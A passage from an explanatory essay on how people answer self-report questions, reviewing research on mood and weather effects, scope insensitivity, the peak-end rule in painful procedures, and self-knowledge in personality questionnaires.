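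The economist Angus Deaton found another substantial effect in data from Gallup, the American polling company. People who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives moderately lower than people who had not. Unlike a changed correlation, this effect moves the average, so a polling company that added political questions one year could report a fall in national well-being that had not happened. But the effect disappeared when the interviewer asked a question between the political questions and the life rating that brought people's attention back to their own lives. Lucas takes this as a sign that such effects, even when real, are easy to prevent.

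### Mood and the weather

People asked to rate their well-being may instead answer the easier question of how they feel at the moment, which they usually know. When researchers asked Canadian adults how they had arrived at such a rating, between 41% and 53% of the reasons they gave referred to their current feelings.

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested whether mood has this influence. In their first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, and those who had described a happy one then reported more satisfaction with their lives than those who had described a sad one. In the second, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, and those called on sunny days reported better moods and more satisfaction with life. But when the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and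 asked in passing what the weather was like, people called on rainy days reported being as satisfied as those called on sunny ones.

Like the music in the assertiveness experiments, the remark about the weather gave people another explanation for a feeling. It did not improve their mood, since mood ratings at the end of the call were no different. Schwarz and Strack use this to rule out the idea that a bad mood affects answers by making people remember bad things about their lives. Blaming the rain would not remove those memories. If the effect is real, people must have been using the mood itself as evidence about their lives, and stopped when they realised where it came from.

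However, the reported effect was surprisingly large. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. People who married in the past year differ from people who were widowed in the past year by only about 1.5 points. The experiment also divided its 84 participants among six combinations of weather and interviewer's remarks, with about 14 people in each.

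Lucas also questions the size of the reported effects. The weather can affect life satisfaction by this route only if it changes mood and mood then changes the rating, so the overall effect is the product of those two effects. If a sad memory lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, ratings of life should fall by 0.3 standard deviations. The published experiments reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the usual effect of such procedures on mood itself. They had an average of 11 people per group, so publication bias may have inflated their results, as it did with ease of retrieval.

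Stevie Yap and colleagues repeated the mood experiments nine times with samples five to ten times as large. Most of the effects were not significant, and together they averaged about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. That is about a quarter of a point on the scale in the weather study. Michael Eid and Ed Diener instead measured people's mood and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months. Mood went up and down a good deal while life satisfaction did not, and the temporary changes in satisfaction were only weakly related to mood.

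Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless used answers from almost a million Americans and found no systematic effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. Simonsohn notes that they also checked whether unusually sunny or cloudy days mattered more, since the original calls took place on carefully chosen days, and found that they did not. He also cites an Australian study with 90,000 observations and describes its effect as basically zero. However, *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016), the paper on that study, reports robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions can be right, because a sample of that size can detect an effect far too small to matter in a survey. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more recent study in China that found slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days.

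Schwarz objected that the 1983 experiment was about how people interpret their moods, and that the large weather studies did not measure mood at all. This is a fair point about the theory. The weather may be too weak to change most people's mood on most days, in which case the weather studies could not show what a real change of mood does. But Yap and colleagues changed people's moods deliberately and still found little effect. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* also put most of its participants into a good or bad mood, and found little or no effect on how they described their working conditions, health and personality. It found some signs of an effect on questions about attitudes, such as job satisfaction, but it ran so many tests that a few would come out positive by chance.

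People in the Canadian study may still have consulted their feelings, as they said they did. "I feel good" can describe how someone has felt for months or how they feel this afternoon, and only the afternoon's feeling should change with the weather.

### How stable are the answers?

If people made up a new answer each time from whatever was on their minds, their answers should vary between occasions. Schwarz and Strack cite correlations of around 0.40 between ratings of well-being on different occasions, and of no more than 0.60 when people answer the same question twice in an hour. They conclude that the ratings do not reflect a stable inner state. Schimmack and Oishi reviewed such correlations and found higher values.

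Lucas describes a study that found a similar figure but points to a different conclusion. People rated their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of an hour-long interview, and the two ratings correlated at 0.62. They had also rated their lives in previous years. If the interview had changed what they were thinking about, the rating at the end should have matched those earlier answers less well than the rating at the beginning. Both correlated with the earlier answers equally well, at 0.40 to 0.50, so most of the inconsistency within the hour was probably random error.

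Correcting for this error makes people look more consistent over the years. If the reliability of a single rating is 0.62, a correlation of 0.45 between years becomes 0.45 / √(0.62 × 0.62), or about 0.73. Other estimates from long-running surveys, which range from about 0.67 to 0.75 for a single life-satisfaction question, would make the corrected correlation somewhat lower. People whose ratings change from 7 to 8 within an hour still keep roughly the same position relative to other people for years.

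Schwarz and Strack's account allows for some of this stability, because certain things, such as a person's main worries, come to mind every time. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* replies that the experiments with prompts and reminders do not explain the stability, because they were designed to show what makes answers change.

Ruth could give very stable answers to the wrong question if she always rates her life by how cheerful a person she is. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the ratings with something else. Lucas reports an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own well-being and ratings by others who know them. Friends could also be judging by cheerfulness, so this is limited evidence. But low life satisfaction also predicts suicidal behaviour, and low job satisfaction predicts leaving the job, which would be unlikely if the ratings depended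 mainly on the weather or the previous question.

### What would you pay to save the birds?

Questions about what something is worth in money may be easier to get wrong. Ruth has thought about whether her life is going well, but she has probably never considered what she would pay to stop birds drowning in oil. Governments and courts sometimes need such figures, for instance to decide what a company owes after an oil spill. Economists get them from a kind of survey called contingent valuation, in which they describe a public good, such as a protected species or a clean lake, and ask people what they would pay for it.

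In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migratory birds were drowning. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average was only a tenth higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, a pattern economists call insensitivity to scope.

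A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds cannot be expected to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, and people may care less about each additional bird once many are safe. But taken literally, the averages imply that saving the first 2,000 birds is worth $80 and saving the next 198,000 is worth $8 in total.

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued in 1999 that people who answer such questions are using dollars to express an attitude. On their account, Ruth reads about the ponds and pictures one exhausted bird with its feathers covered in oil. The picture upsets her, and she chooses an amount of money that matches how upset she is. The number of birds hardly affects her answer, because she pictures the same bird whether the number is 2,000 or 200,000. This account includes all four steps of substitution, with a feeling about a typical bird replacing the value of saving a given number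 of birds.

Kahneman and his colleagues' main evidence that dollar answers express attitudes came from comparing public issues. Dollar answers ranked the issues in much the same order as other measures of attitude did, such as ratings of how important a problem is. This theory also explains why people give such different amounts. Unlike a rating scale, dollars have no upper limit, so two people who are equally upset may write down $10 and $200.

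Many economists disputed the evidence about scope. Michael Hanemann criticised the bird study because the researchers had recruited people in shopping malls and let them fill in the survey on their own. The survey's wording may also have hidden the differences, because besides giving the numbers of birds, it described them as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, and a reader could reasonably regard all three as small. Richard Carson listed more than thirty other studies in which people who read about a larger benefit offered significantly more. He argued that insensitivity mostly appears when a survey is vague about what people would get or how they would pay. Both sides had a stake in whether the method worked, since Exxon, which faced claims for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the bird study, and Carson had led the survey that Alaska commissioned to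 value the damage.

Carson's studies show that people do not generally ignore quantity, but they do not show that people respond to it enough. In a large survey, even an increase from $80 to $88 could be statistically significant. Economists still disagree about how large the increase should be, because it depends on how quickly people's concern for additional birds declines, which is one of the things the surveys are meant to measure. People who see several quantities side by side usually do offer more for the larger ones. This may be because they care about the numbers but overlook them when they see only one, or because they realise that the researcher expects a difference.

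If Kahneman and his colleagues are right, Ruth's $80 may be an accurate report of how much she cares about the birds, whether or not she had a settled price in mind. But an official would have trouble using it as a price, because dividing the average answers by the number of birds gives four cents a bird for the smallest group and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

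## Do people report what they lived through or what they remember?

Suppose the interviewer asks Ruth how unpleasant her last dental operation was. At any moment during the operation, she could have judged how much it hurt, which would have been an experienced evaluation. Now that the pain has gone, she can only give a remembered evaluation. She may report her memory sincerely and still misstate what she went through. She will probably use the same memory to decide whether to go back.

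### Adding up the moments

To turn experienced evaluations into one figure for a whole episode, a researcher can ask for a rating at equal intervals and add the ratings up:

total pain = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Every interval counts in this sum, so an episode gets worse the longer the pain lasts. Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues proposed in the early 1990s that people judge past episodes in another way. According to their peak-end rule, a remembered evaluation is roughly the average of the most intense moment and the last one:

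remembered pain ≈ (worst rating + last rating) / 2

For a pleasant episode, the formula uses the best moment instead of the worst. It doesn't include the episode's length, and psychologists use the term "duration neglect" for people's apparent disregard of how long an episode lasted.

| Pain in successive intervals | Total | Average | Peak-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 | 21 | 4.2 | 5 |
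| 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The five-interval episode contains all the pain of the episode rated 2, 5, 8, plus more, but the peak-end rule implies that people will remember it as milder. Extra pain at any level increases the total, so this comparison doesn't depend on the debatable assumption behind adding up ratings, that a minute at 8 is as bad as two minutes at 4.

The extra intervals also lower the average, from 5 to 4.2, so someone who judged by average intensity and ignored duration would also remember the longer episode as milder. A researcher could reverse the order of the ratings to tell whether people use the average or the peak and end. An episode of 8, 5, 2 has the same total and average as 2, 5, 8, but a much lower peak-end value.

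Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an early test in which people read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone exposed to loud drilling, for example. Readers judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be a much less unpleasant episode than 2, 5, 8. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and adding duration raised this by only 3 percentage points. But the readers saw only numbers, and a short row of numbers may draw attention to the highest and the last.

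### Sixty seconds in cold water, or ninety

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people who had felt the pain themselves would choose more of it over less. Thirty-two male students at the University of California held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the researchers gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. Half did the long trial first. The students rated their discomfort from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two trials to repeat.

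Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. Average discomfort after 60 seconds was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra half-minute. If the worst moment came at about 60 seconds, the peak-end value was about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Not everybody felt the warming, and of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

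In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten. But across both samples, 46 of 69 people chose the long trial, which would be very unlikely without a preference.

Most of the students (17) correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, while nine reported no difference and six thought it had been shorter. Their choices were closely related to their judgements of which trial had caused more overall discomfort (r = 0.80), but only weakly related to their judgements of duration (r = 0.16).

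Most also said that the long trial had caused less overall discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues call this wrong, since the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. But a student who took "overall discomfort" to mean how uncomfortable the water was on average would have been right. The choice of the long trial is harder to defend. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds at 14°C would choose another half-minute in slowly warming water over a dry towel. They conclude that students picked the long trial because they disliked the memory of it less. The experiment didn't offer students a towel, so this part of the argument is a guess, though a plausible one.

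The warmer water lowered the average discomfort as well as the final discomfort, so the experiment is better evidence that people neglect duration than that they judge by the peak and the end in particular.

### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute, then judged the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Patients' judgements of total pain correlated with the worst pain they had reported and the pain in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients didn't remember the long ones as particularly bad. Doctors and nurses who rated the patients'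 discomfort without seeing the patients' own ratings showed the same pattern.

Long procedures may have differed from short ones in other ways, for instance if doctors who worked slowly also worked more gently. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), a later trial with 682 outpatients, dealt with this problem by assigning the endings at random. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short time at the end without moving it, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than the examination. These patients found the last moments less painful and remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. They ranked it 4.1 on average among eight unpleasant experiences, where 8 was the worst, compared with 4.6 in the other group.

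About half of all patients came back for another colonoscopy during a median follow-up of 5.3 years. The odds of returning were 1.41 times as high among patients who had the longer procedure, after adjusting for medical history and results. In two otherwise similar groups, this would mean about 55% returning instead of 46%. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the difference in memory (p = 0.038, compared with 0.002 for the rankings), but it is more informative than another rating because it concerns what patients did years later.

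### Peaks, ends and averages in daily life

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on how people evaluate past experiences. How people felt at the peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with how they later evaluated it (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while the experience's duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end effect is much better supported than the ease-of-retrieval effect. However, people's average feeling over the whole experience predicted their later evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

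The peak, the end and the average are hard to separate as predictors because someone whose best moment was very good usually also felt better on average. To show that people give peaks and ends more weight than other moments, researchers have to check whether adding them improves a prediction based on the average. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, peak and end discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to predict how much discomfort people remembered, while the total did not.

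In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) ran this check on four weeks of ordinary life. They used experience sampling, prompting people several times a day to report how happy they were. The 1,889 participants, mostly German and mostly women, gave 131,575 reports. At the end, all participants rated how happy they were in general, and some also answered one of two questions about the past four weeks. The table shows how much of the variation in these answers the researchers could explain from the earlier reports.

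| Wording | People | Average alone | Average, best moment and last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 1,889 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 411 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What was your average response to "I feel happy"? | 374 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The average accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. The best and last moments added 2.4 percentage points for happiness in general and less than one point for the other wordings. When Scharbert and colleagues used the best and last whole weeks instead, they gained between 1.2 and 1.4 points for each of the three wordings. But a week is a quarter of the period, so it overlaps heavily with the average. An effect of the last report may also come from people's mood while they answered the final questionnaire.

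Participants recalled being happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more anxious, by 1.2 standard deviations when asked about the past four weeks. They seem to have remembered the month as more emotional than it was.

Peaks and ends matter less in daily life, perhaps because feelings are usually less intense. Pain during a colonoscopy rises and falls sharply, but most days have no moment that stands out as clearly. A 2026 paper, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, cites a study of three national samples in which people evaluated a whole day. The average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted their evaluation, and people largely ignored how the day ended.

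### From memories to beliefs about oneself

Ruth might remember this morning's visit to the dentist in detail, but she can't recall every hour of the past year when asked how happy she has been. Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed in 2002 that people use different sources to answer such questions, depending on how far back they have to look. *Why Researchers Should Think "Real-Time"* (Schwarz, 2011) describes their account. People can report a feeling by introspection while it lasts, but it soon fades, and they remember the events around it better than the feeling itself. For a recent episode, they can recall what happened and reconstruct how they must have felt. For a long period, or for how they usually feel, they rely on general beliefs. Ruth, for example, might answer from her beliefs that she is a cheerful person and that she hates dentists.

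On this account, Ruth's report about the past year relies largely on her beliefs about herself. A friend who knew her well could use many of the same beliefs to answer for her. Her report can still be accurate, but only if those beliefs are accurate.

What parents believe about time with their children may differ from their daily experience of it. In the 1970s, a representative sample of Americans rated how much they enjoyed 28 activities. They rated four activities with their children highest, and grocery shopping and cleaning the house lowest. In 2004, Kahneman, Schwarz and three colleagues published a study of 909 employed women in Texas who described the previous day episode by episode. In these reports, taking care of children ranked just above the least enjoyable activities, which were working, housework and commuting.

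Schwarz thinks a parent asked about time with her children recalls an outing or a bedtime story, and forgets the hours when she was also cooking or trying to get them dressed. Admitting that one dislikes time with one's children is also more embarrassing than saying they were difficult last night. But the two surveys also sampled different populations, about thirty years apart, and the phrase "taking care of my children" may bring to mind less pleasant activities than playing with them or reading to them.

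The experience-sampling study tested Robinson and Clore's account. Scharbert and colleagues reasoned that if people answer general questions from beliefs about themselves, single moments should influence those answers least. Instead, the best moment had more weight in answers about happiness in general (0.13) than in answers to the other two wordings (0.02 and 0.01). On the same scale, the average had weights of 0.47 to 0.67. The account could still hold if memorable moments shape people's beliefs about themselves. Scharbert and colleagues give the example of someone who learns more about how neurotic she is from a handful of stressful situations than from a month of uneventful ones.

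Other evidence fits the account better. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* also cites research in which an event's peak and end predicted people's evaluations soon afterward, but less well as time passed. The researchers placed this change between three and seven weeks after the event, when people began to rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like.

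### Problems with measuring feelings as they happen

If memory distorts reports of feelings, it seems best to ask people about their feelings as they have them. Experience sampling does this, but it is expensive for researchers and tiresome for participants. The Texas study used a cheaper alternative called the day reconstruction method. Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or walking the dog, and write a short private diary. They then record when each episode began and ended, where they were, who was with them and how they felt. They complete the diary before they see the questions about feelings, so that the questions don't influence which episodes they include. The procedure takes 45 to 75 minutes.

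Both methods still depend on self-reports, and asking the same question many times, each time about a short period, can change how people interpret it. Ruth may interpret "How often have you been irritated?" differently when it covers the past half-hour than when it covers the past six months. Few people are seriously annoyed every half-hour, so she would reasonably assume the researcher wants to hear about small annoyances. Schwarz points out that she might then compare each small irritation with other small ones and rate some as intense. A researcher who took her ratings at face value would conclude she is often very angry.

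Repeated questions may also lead people to exaggerate how much they change. Brendan Baird and Richard Lucas asked some people how extraverted they were in several situations and asked others about only one. The differences between situations were bigger when each person answered about several. These people may have assumed that the researchers were interested in the differences. Someone who receives five prompts a day could make the same assumption and report more ups and downs than she feels.

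Averaging many reports doesn't remove every kind of error. We can think of each report as a sum:

report = feeling + personal habit + random error

The habit might be choosing high numbers whatever the question. If Ruth makes 64 reports and their random errors are independent, averaging the reports cuts the typical random error to an eighth of what it is in a single report, because √64 = 8. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of her habit, which is the same in every report. With less random error left, such habits can account for a larger share of the differences between people's averages.

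Lucas reviews studies that compared day reconstruction with general questions about well-being. Answers to the general questions agreed with ratings by friends and relatives, and with other relevant facts about people's lives, at least as well as the day reconstructions did. This is surprising if reports made closer to the event are more accurate. But the two methods may measure different things, and friends' ratings may be closer to a person's view of her life than to her feelings on a particular day. If so, the agreement shows that answers to general questions contain real information about the person, even where they differ from her momentary feelings. It doesn't show that these answers measure experience more accurately than day reconstruction does.

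### Which evaluation shows what a person values?

Researchers often treat what people choose to do again as a sign of what they value, and by that standard remembered feelings are a good guide. In 2003, Derrick Wirtz and colleagues followed college students before, during and after their spring-break holidays. The students expected and remembered stronger feelings, pleasant and unpleasant, than they reported while they were away. How much they wanted to repeat the holiday depended more on how they remembered it than on how they had felt during it. However, the students reported both their memories and their wish to repeat the holiday after it ended, so a good mood when they answered might have raised both ratings. The colonoscopy trial avoids this weakness because it recorded whether patients came back.

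Memory would predict people's choices even if they misremembered which experience had been better, because they have little else to base their choices on. The students in the cold-water experiment relied on their memories and chose more pain. Their choice shows which trial they remembered more favourably, but it is disputed whether it also shows what they valued.

Kahneman argued that experience matters apart from how people remember it. A student who later remembers the extra 30 seconds favorably was still in pain for longer. In 1999 he proposed that reports made in the moment come closer to an objective measure of happiness, because they avoid mistakes in recalling and combining feelings. A government that relied only on remembered evaluations could neglect long periods of dull misery, such as a daily commute, because these periods have no striking peak and people disregard their length.

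Others reply that people can reasonably judge a period of life as a whole, and that minutes of feeling need not all count equally. Barbara Fredrickson, who worked on the cold-water experiment, later emphasised in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000) that particular moments can have personal meaning. For example, the worst moment of an illness may show someone how much she can bear. Scharbert and colleagues add that the end of a month gives information about where a person's life is heading. Lucas defines well-being as a person's own evaluation of her life, so she decides how much each part matters, which she cannot do if her well-being is calculated by adding up moments.

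These replies are more convincing for a year or a marriage than for a hand in cold water, where the last half-minute has no meaning and leads to nothing else. Judging a life as a whole can also have odd results. In an experiment by Ed Diener and colleagues, people rated a very happy life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy. Someone may sincerely think the shorter life is better as a whole. But most people living that life would presumably still want the five years, much as most people with a hand in cold water would want to take it out.

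People also value things that they neither enjoy at the time nor remember as enjoyable. A woman might spend every Sunday with her father, who has dementia, and feel tired and sad for most of the afternoon. She might remember the visits as hard, but be ashamed to stop. Ratings made during the visits or from memory wouldn't show how much the visits matter to her, because both measure how the visits feel. Similarly, the Texas mothers' low ratings of childcare are not evidence that they cared little about their children.

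When only pain is at stake, we could ask people which evaluation they endorse once they know about both. Kahneman and colleagues expected the answer to depend on how one asks. They thought few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain in order to remember the procedure as less bad, but patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one again. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, presents this as a moral problem for doctors, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that it poses no serious dilemma.

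Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, accepts that patients with better memories of a procedure may return for examinations that protect their health. He objects that doctors who prolong the discomfort without telling patients deny them the chance to refuse. Telling them might spoil the effect, since they would know that the last few minutes served no medical purpose. The patients in the 2003 trial didn't know why their procedure lasted longer, so their return visits don't show whether they would have approved of the reason.

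## What do personality and value questionnaires measure?

The interviewer now hands Ruth a personality questionnaire. One item is "I am someone who is reliable", and she marks how strongly she agrees on a scale from 1 to 5. Many personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to new ideas. Ruth's answer counts towards her conscientiousness score.

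She might try to remember promises she has kept or broken. She might think of what her sister says about her, compare herself with her colleagues, or consider how much she would like to be reliable. She might also just know the answer, as she knows her shoe size. Shchebetenko's preprint *Personality Reported* allows for all of these, and distinguishes what a person regularly does from her opinion of it. A questionnaire records the opinion, and researchers have to find out how well it matches the behaviour.

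### Trait ratings without memories

If Ruth could answer only by recalling examples, she would be unable to answer if she lost those memories. Psychologists have tested this with people who lost their episodic memory (the ability to recall particular events from their own lives) but kept much of their semantic memory (general knowledge).

Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, describe W.J., an 18-year-old student who injured her head in a fall. Five days later, she could not recall any events from the previous six or seven months, which included her first term at college. She knew which classes she had taken but could not remember sitting in one. The researchers gave her a list of 80 traits and asked how well each had described her since she arrived at college. She rated herself again four weeks later, when her memories had returned, and her answers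 agreed with the earlier ones.

W.J. still remembered parts of her time at high school, so she could have relied on those memories. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) answer this objection in *Is there something special about the self?* with the case of D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. He could not recall anything he had ever done. They also discuss K.C., who lost all his episodic memories in a motorcycle accident, and R.J., a young man with autism who had probably never developed a normal ability to recall events.

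| Person | Agreement between his own ratings on two occasions | Agreement with a relative's ratings of him |
|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 78% | 73% (mother) |
| D.B. | r = 0.69 (comparison group 0.74) | r = 0.64, daughter (comparison group 0.62) |
| R.J. | r = 0.86 (comparison group 0.78) | r = 0.56, mother (comparison group 0.50) |

D.B. and R.J. described themselves about as consistently as people with normal memories, and agreed with their relatives about as well. D.B. seems to have kept some knowledge specifically about himself. Agreement alone wouldn't show this, because two people who know nothing about a man might both guess that he is more kind than cruel. But such guesses should also have helped D.B. describe his daughter, and his ratings of her correlated at only 0.23 with her own, compared with 0.61 for parents in the comparison group.

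Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004), in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits*, conclude that people store summaries of their traits, such as "usually stubborn" or "rarely rude", and look them up when asked. Experiments with healthy people support this. Deciding whether a trait word described them did not help people recall an occasion when they had shown that trait. It should have helped if they had decided by searching their memories for such occasions. People also answered five or six seconds faster, on average, when they could use a summary than when they had to work from remembered events. When they had no summary for a trait, they did use remembered events.

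This would help explain why recalling six or twelve assertive acts made no significant difference to self-ratings in the large replications. However, there are few amnesia cases, and although they show that people can rate themselves without remembering events, people with intact memories may still consult theirs. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) tested a more recent patient who had lost his memories of the past and was also less certain about his traits.

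A summary can also go out of date. K.C.'s personality changed after his accident, and his ratings matched his new personality, so he must have updated his opinion of himself without being able to recall what he had done. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) found that K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, had not updated hers. She accurately described the person she had been before her illness. *Who Are You?* reports a similar pattern in seven people who could not form new memories. Their self-ratings were stable over a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings, and the gap shrank when the caregivers rated them as they had been in the past. Ruth's answer could be consistent and sincere, yet describe how reliable she was ten years ago.

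Ruth may have inferred her stored summary over the years from her own behaviour and from what people told her, so the summary is not evidence of introspection.

### Reliable compared with whom?

"Reliable" has no fixed amount attached to it, so Ruth has to judge herself against somebody. If she uses the people around her, her rating will depend on them as well as on her:

rating = midpoint + k × (own behaviour − average behaviour in the group)

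Here k is how strongly she reacts to the difference. If people in one country keep nine promises in ten and people in another keep six, someone who keeps seven would give herself a low rating in the first country and a high one in the second. The average rating would be at the midpoint in both, so a researcher would find no difference between the two populations.

*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) called this the reference-group effect. Experts on the two regions agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning they give more weight to the group and less to the individual, but questionnaires did not show this. The expected difference grew when Heine and colleagues changed the group people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds who lived in the same country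 also differed more than people in different countries did, which makes sense if people living in the same country share a standard.

The experts could have been wrong, since some cross-cultural psychologists regard the belief that East Asians are collectivist as a stereotype that the data do not support. In that case, the lack of a difference in the questionnaire results was accurate. The experiment with comparison groups still shows that people's answers depend on whom they compare themselves with, but it can't show which comparison gives the true answer. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a preprint that revisits the question using two large international surveys, describes the effect as widely discussed but under-examined.

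Different standards can also distort comparisons within one country, for instance between Ruth, who works with air-traffic controllers, and a friend who works with musicians. Changing the response format doesn't seem to help. In the experiments in *How are personality judgments made*, context affected personality judgements in the same way whether people answered on a seven-point scale or chose between two options.

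### Agreeing with everything and looking good

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In a survey that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. About 57% of another group agreed with the reverse, that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. If the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

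Test designers deal with this by including items that point in opposite directions. Suppose Ruth's honest answers would be 4 for "I am someone who is reliable" and 2 for "I am someone who is careless", but she adds a point to everything and answers 5 and 3. The researcher reverses the second item by subtracting her answer from 6, which gives 3. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, the same score her honest answers would have given. The method cancels the habit completely only if Ruth has room to move up on both items, which she wouldn't if her honest answer for reliability were already 5.

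Balanced items don't remove the bias that comes from wanting to look good, because someone who wants to seem reliable will agree with the flattering statement and reject the unflattering one. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* looked for this bias in 152 samples totaling 33,033 people. On average, people's ratings of themselves differed from others' ratings of them by only 0.038 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that people generally inflate their Big Five scores. But friends and relatives may be generous too, and if they flatter Ruth as much as she flatters herself, comparing the averages will not reveal it.

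The bias also varies between cultures. Heine and Hamamura (2007) combined 91 comparisons of how much Westerners and East Asians enhance their view of themselves, and found that Westerners did so by 0.84 standard deviations more. If scores were normally distributed, the average Westerner would self-enhance more than about 80% of East Asians. A difference in self-ratings between the two populations may therefore come partly from modesty.

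People can also distort their answers deliberately. Haeffel and Howard (2010), in *Self-Report*, describe two studies in which researchers offered participants $100 for the best score on a questionnaire about how they explain good and bad events. The money made no significant difference, even when combined with coaching. But it isn't obvious which answers score well on that questionnaire, whereas any job applicant can see which answer to "I am someone who is reliable" an employer would prefer.

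### What acquaintances know

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the personality psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that whether people or their friends better judge a trait depends on how visible the trait is and how much is at stake in having it. Ruth can feel anxious without showing it, so she should know her own anxiety best. Her friends should be better judges of her intelligence, because she has more reason than they do to care how intelligent she is.

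She tested the model on 165 people, who rated themselves and received ratings from friends and from strangers they had just met. Washington University in St. Louis's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tests she used to check the ratings. Participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, while researchers watched who took charge. They also gave a two-minute talk about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while stern experimenters filmed them in a cramped room.

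People judged their own anxiety and related traits more accurately than others did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and even strangers judged extraversion as well as anyone. Vazire wrote in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality. Some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. Close friends gave very positive ratings, but the highest ones went to the people who deserved them.

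We would expect the advantage for anxiety if people have privileged access to their feelings. But the comparison with observers isn't strict, because the friends had not seen everything the person had done or heard everything she had said. Averaging several friends' ratings also cancels some of their individual errors, which gives them a statistical advantage over one person.

Reliability is desirable and fairly easy to see, so under Vazire's model Ruth's colleagues may judge it at least as well as she does. Consistent with this, *An other perspective on personality*, which combined many studies, found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings, and added information that self-ratings lacked. Knowing the person intimately made observers much more accurate about traits that are hard to see, but hardly more accurate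 about agreeableness, which people tend to judge as good or bad. In an experiment that W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes, acquaintances also predicted people's assertiveness in a laboratory better than the people themselves did.

Ruth and her colleagues would probably disagree only slightly. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021) collected 1,554 descriptions of 921 people from others who knew them. These correlated with self-ratings at 0.63 to 0.72 for four of the Big Five traits and at 0.42 for openness. Taking part was voluntary, so people who expected a friend to see them differently may have been less likely to do so.

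### Behaviour in daily life

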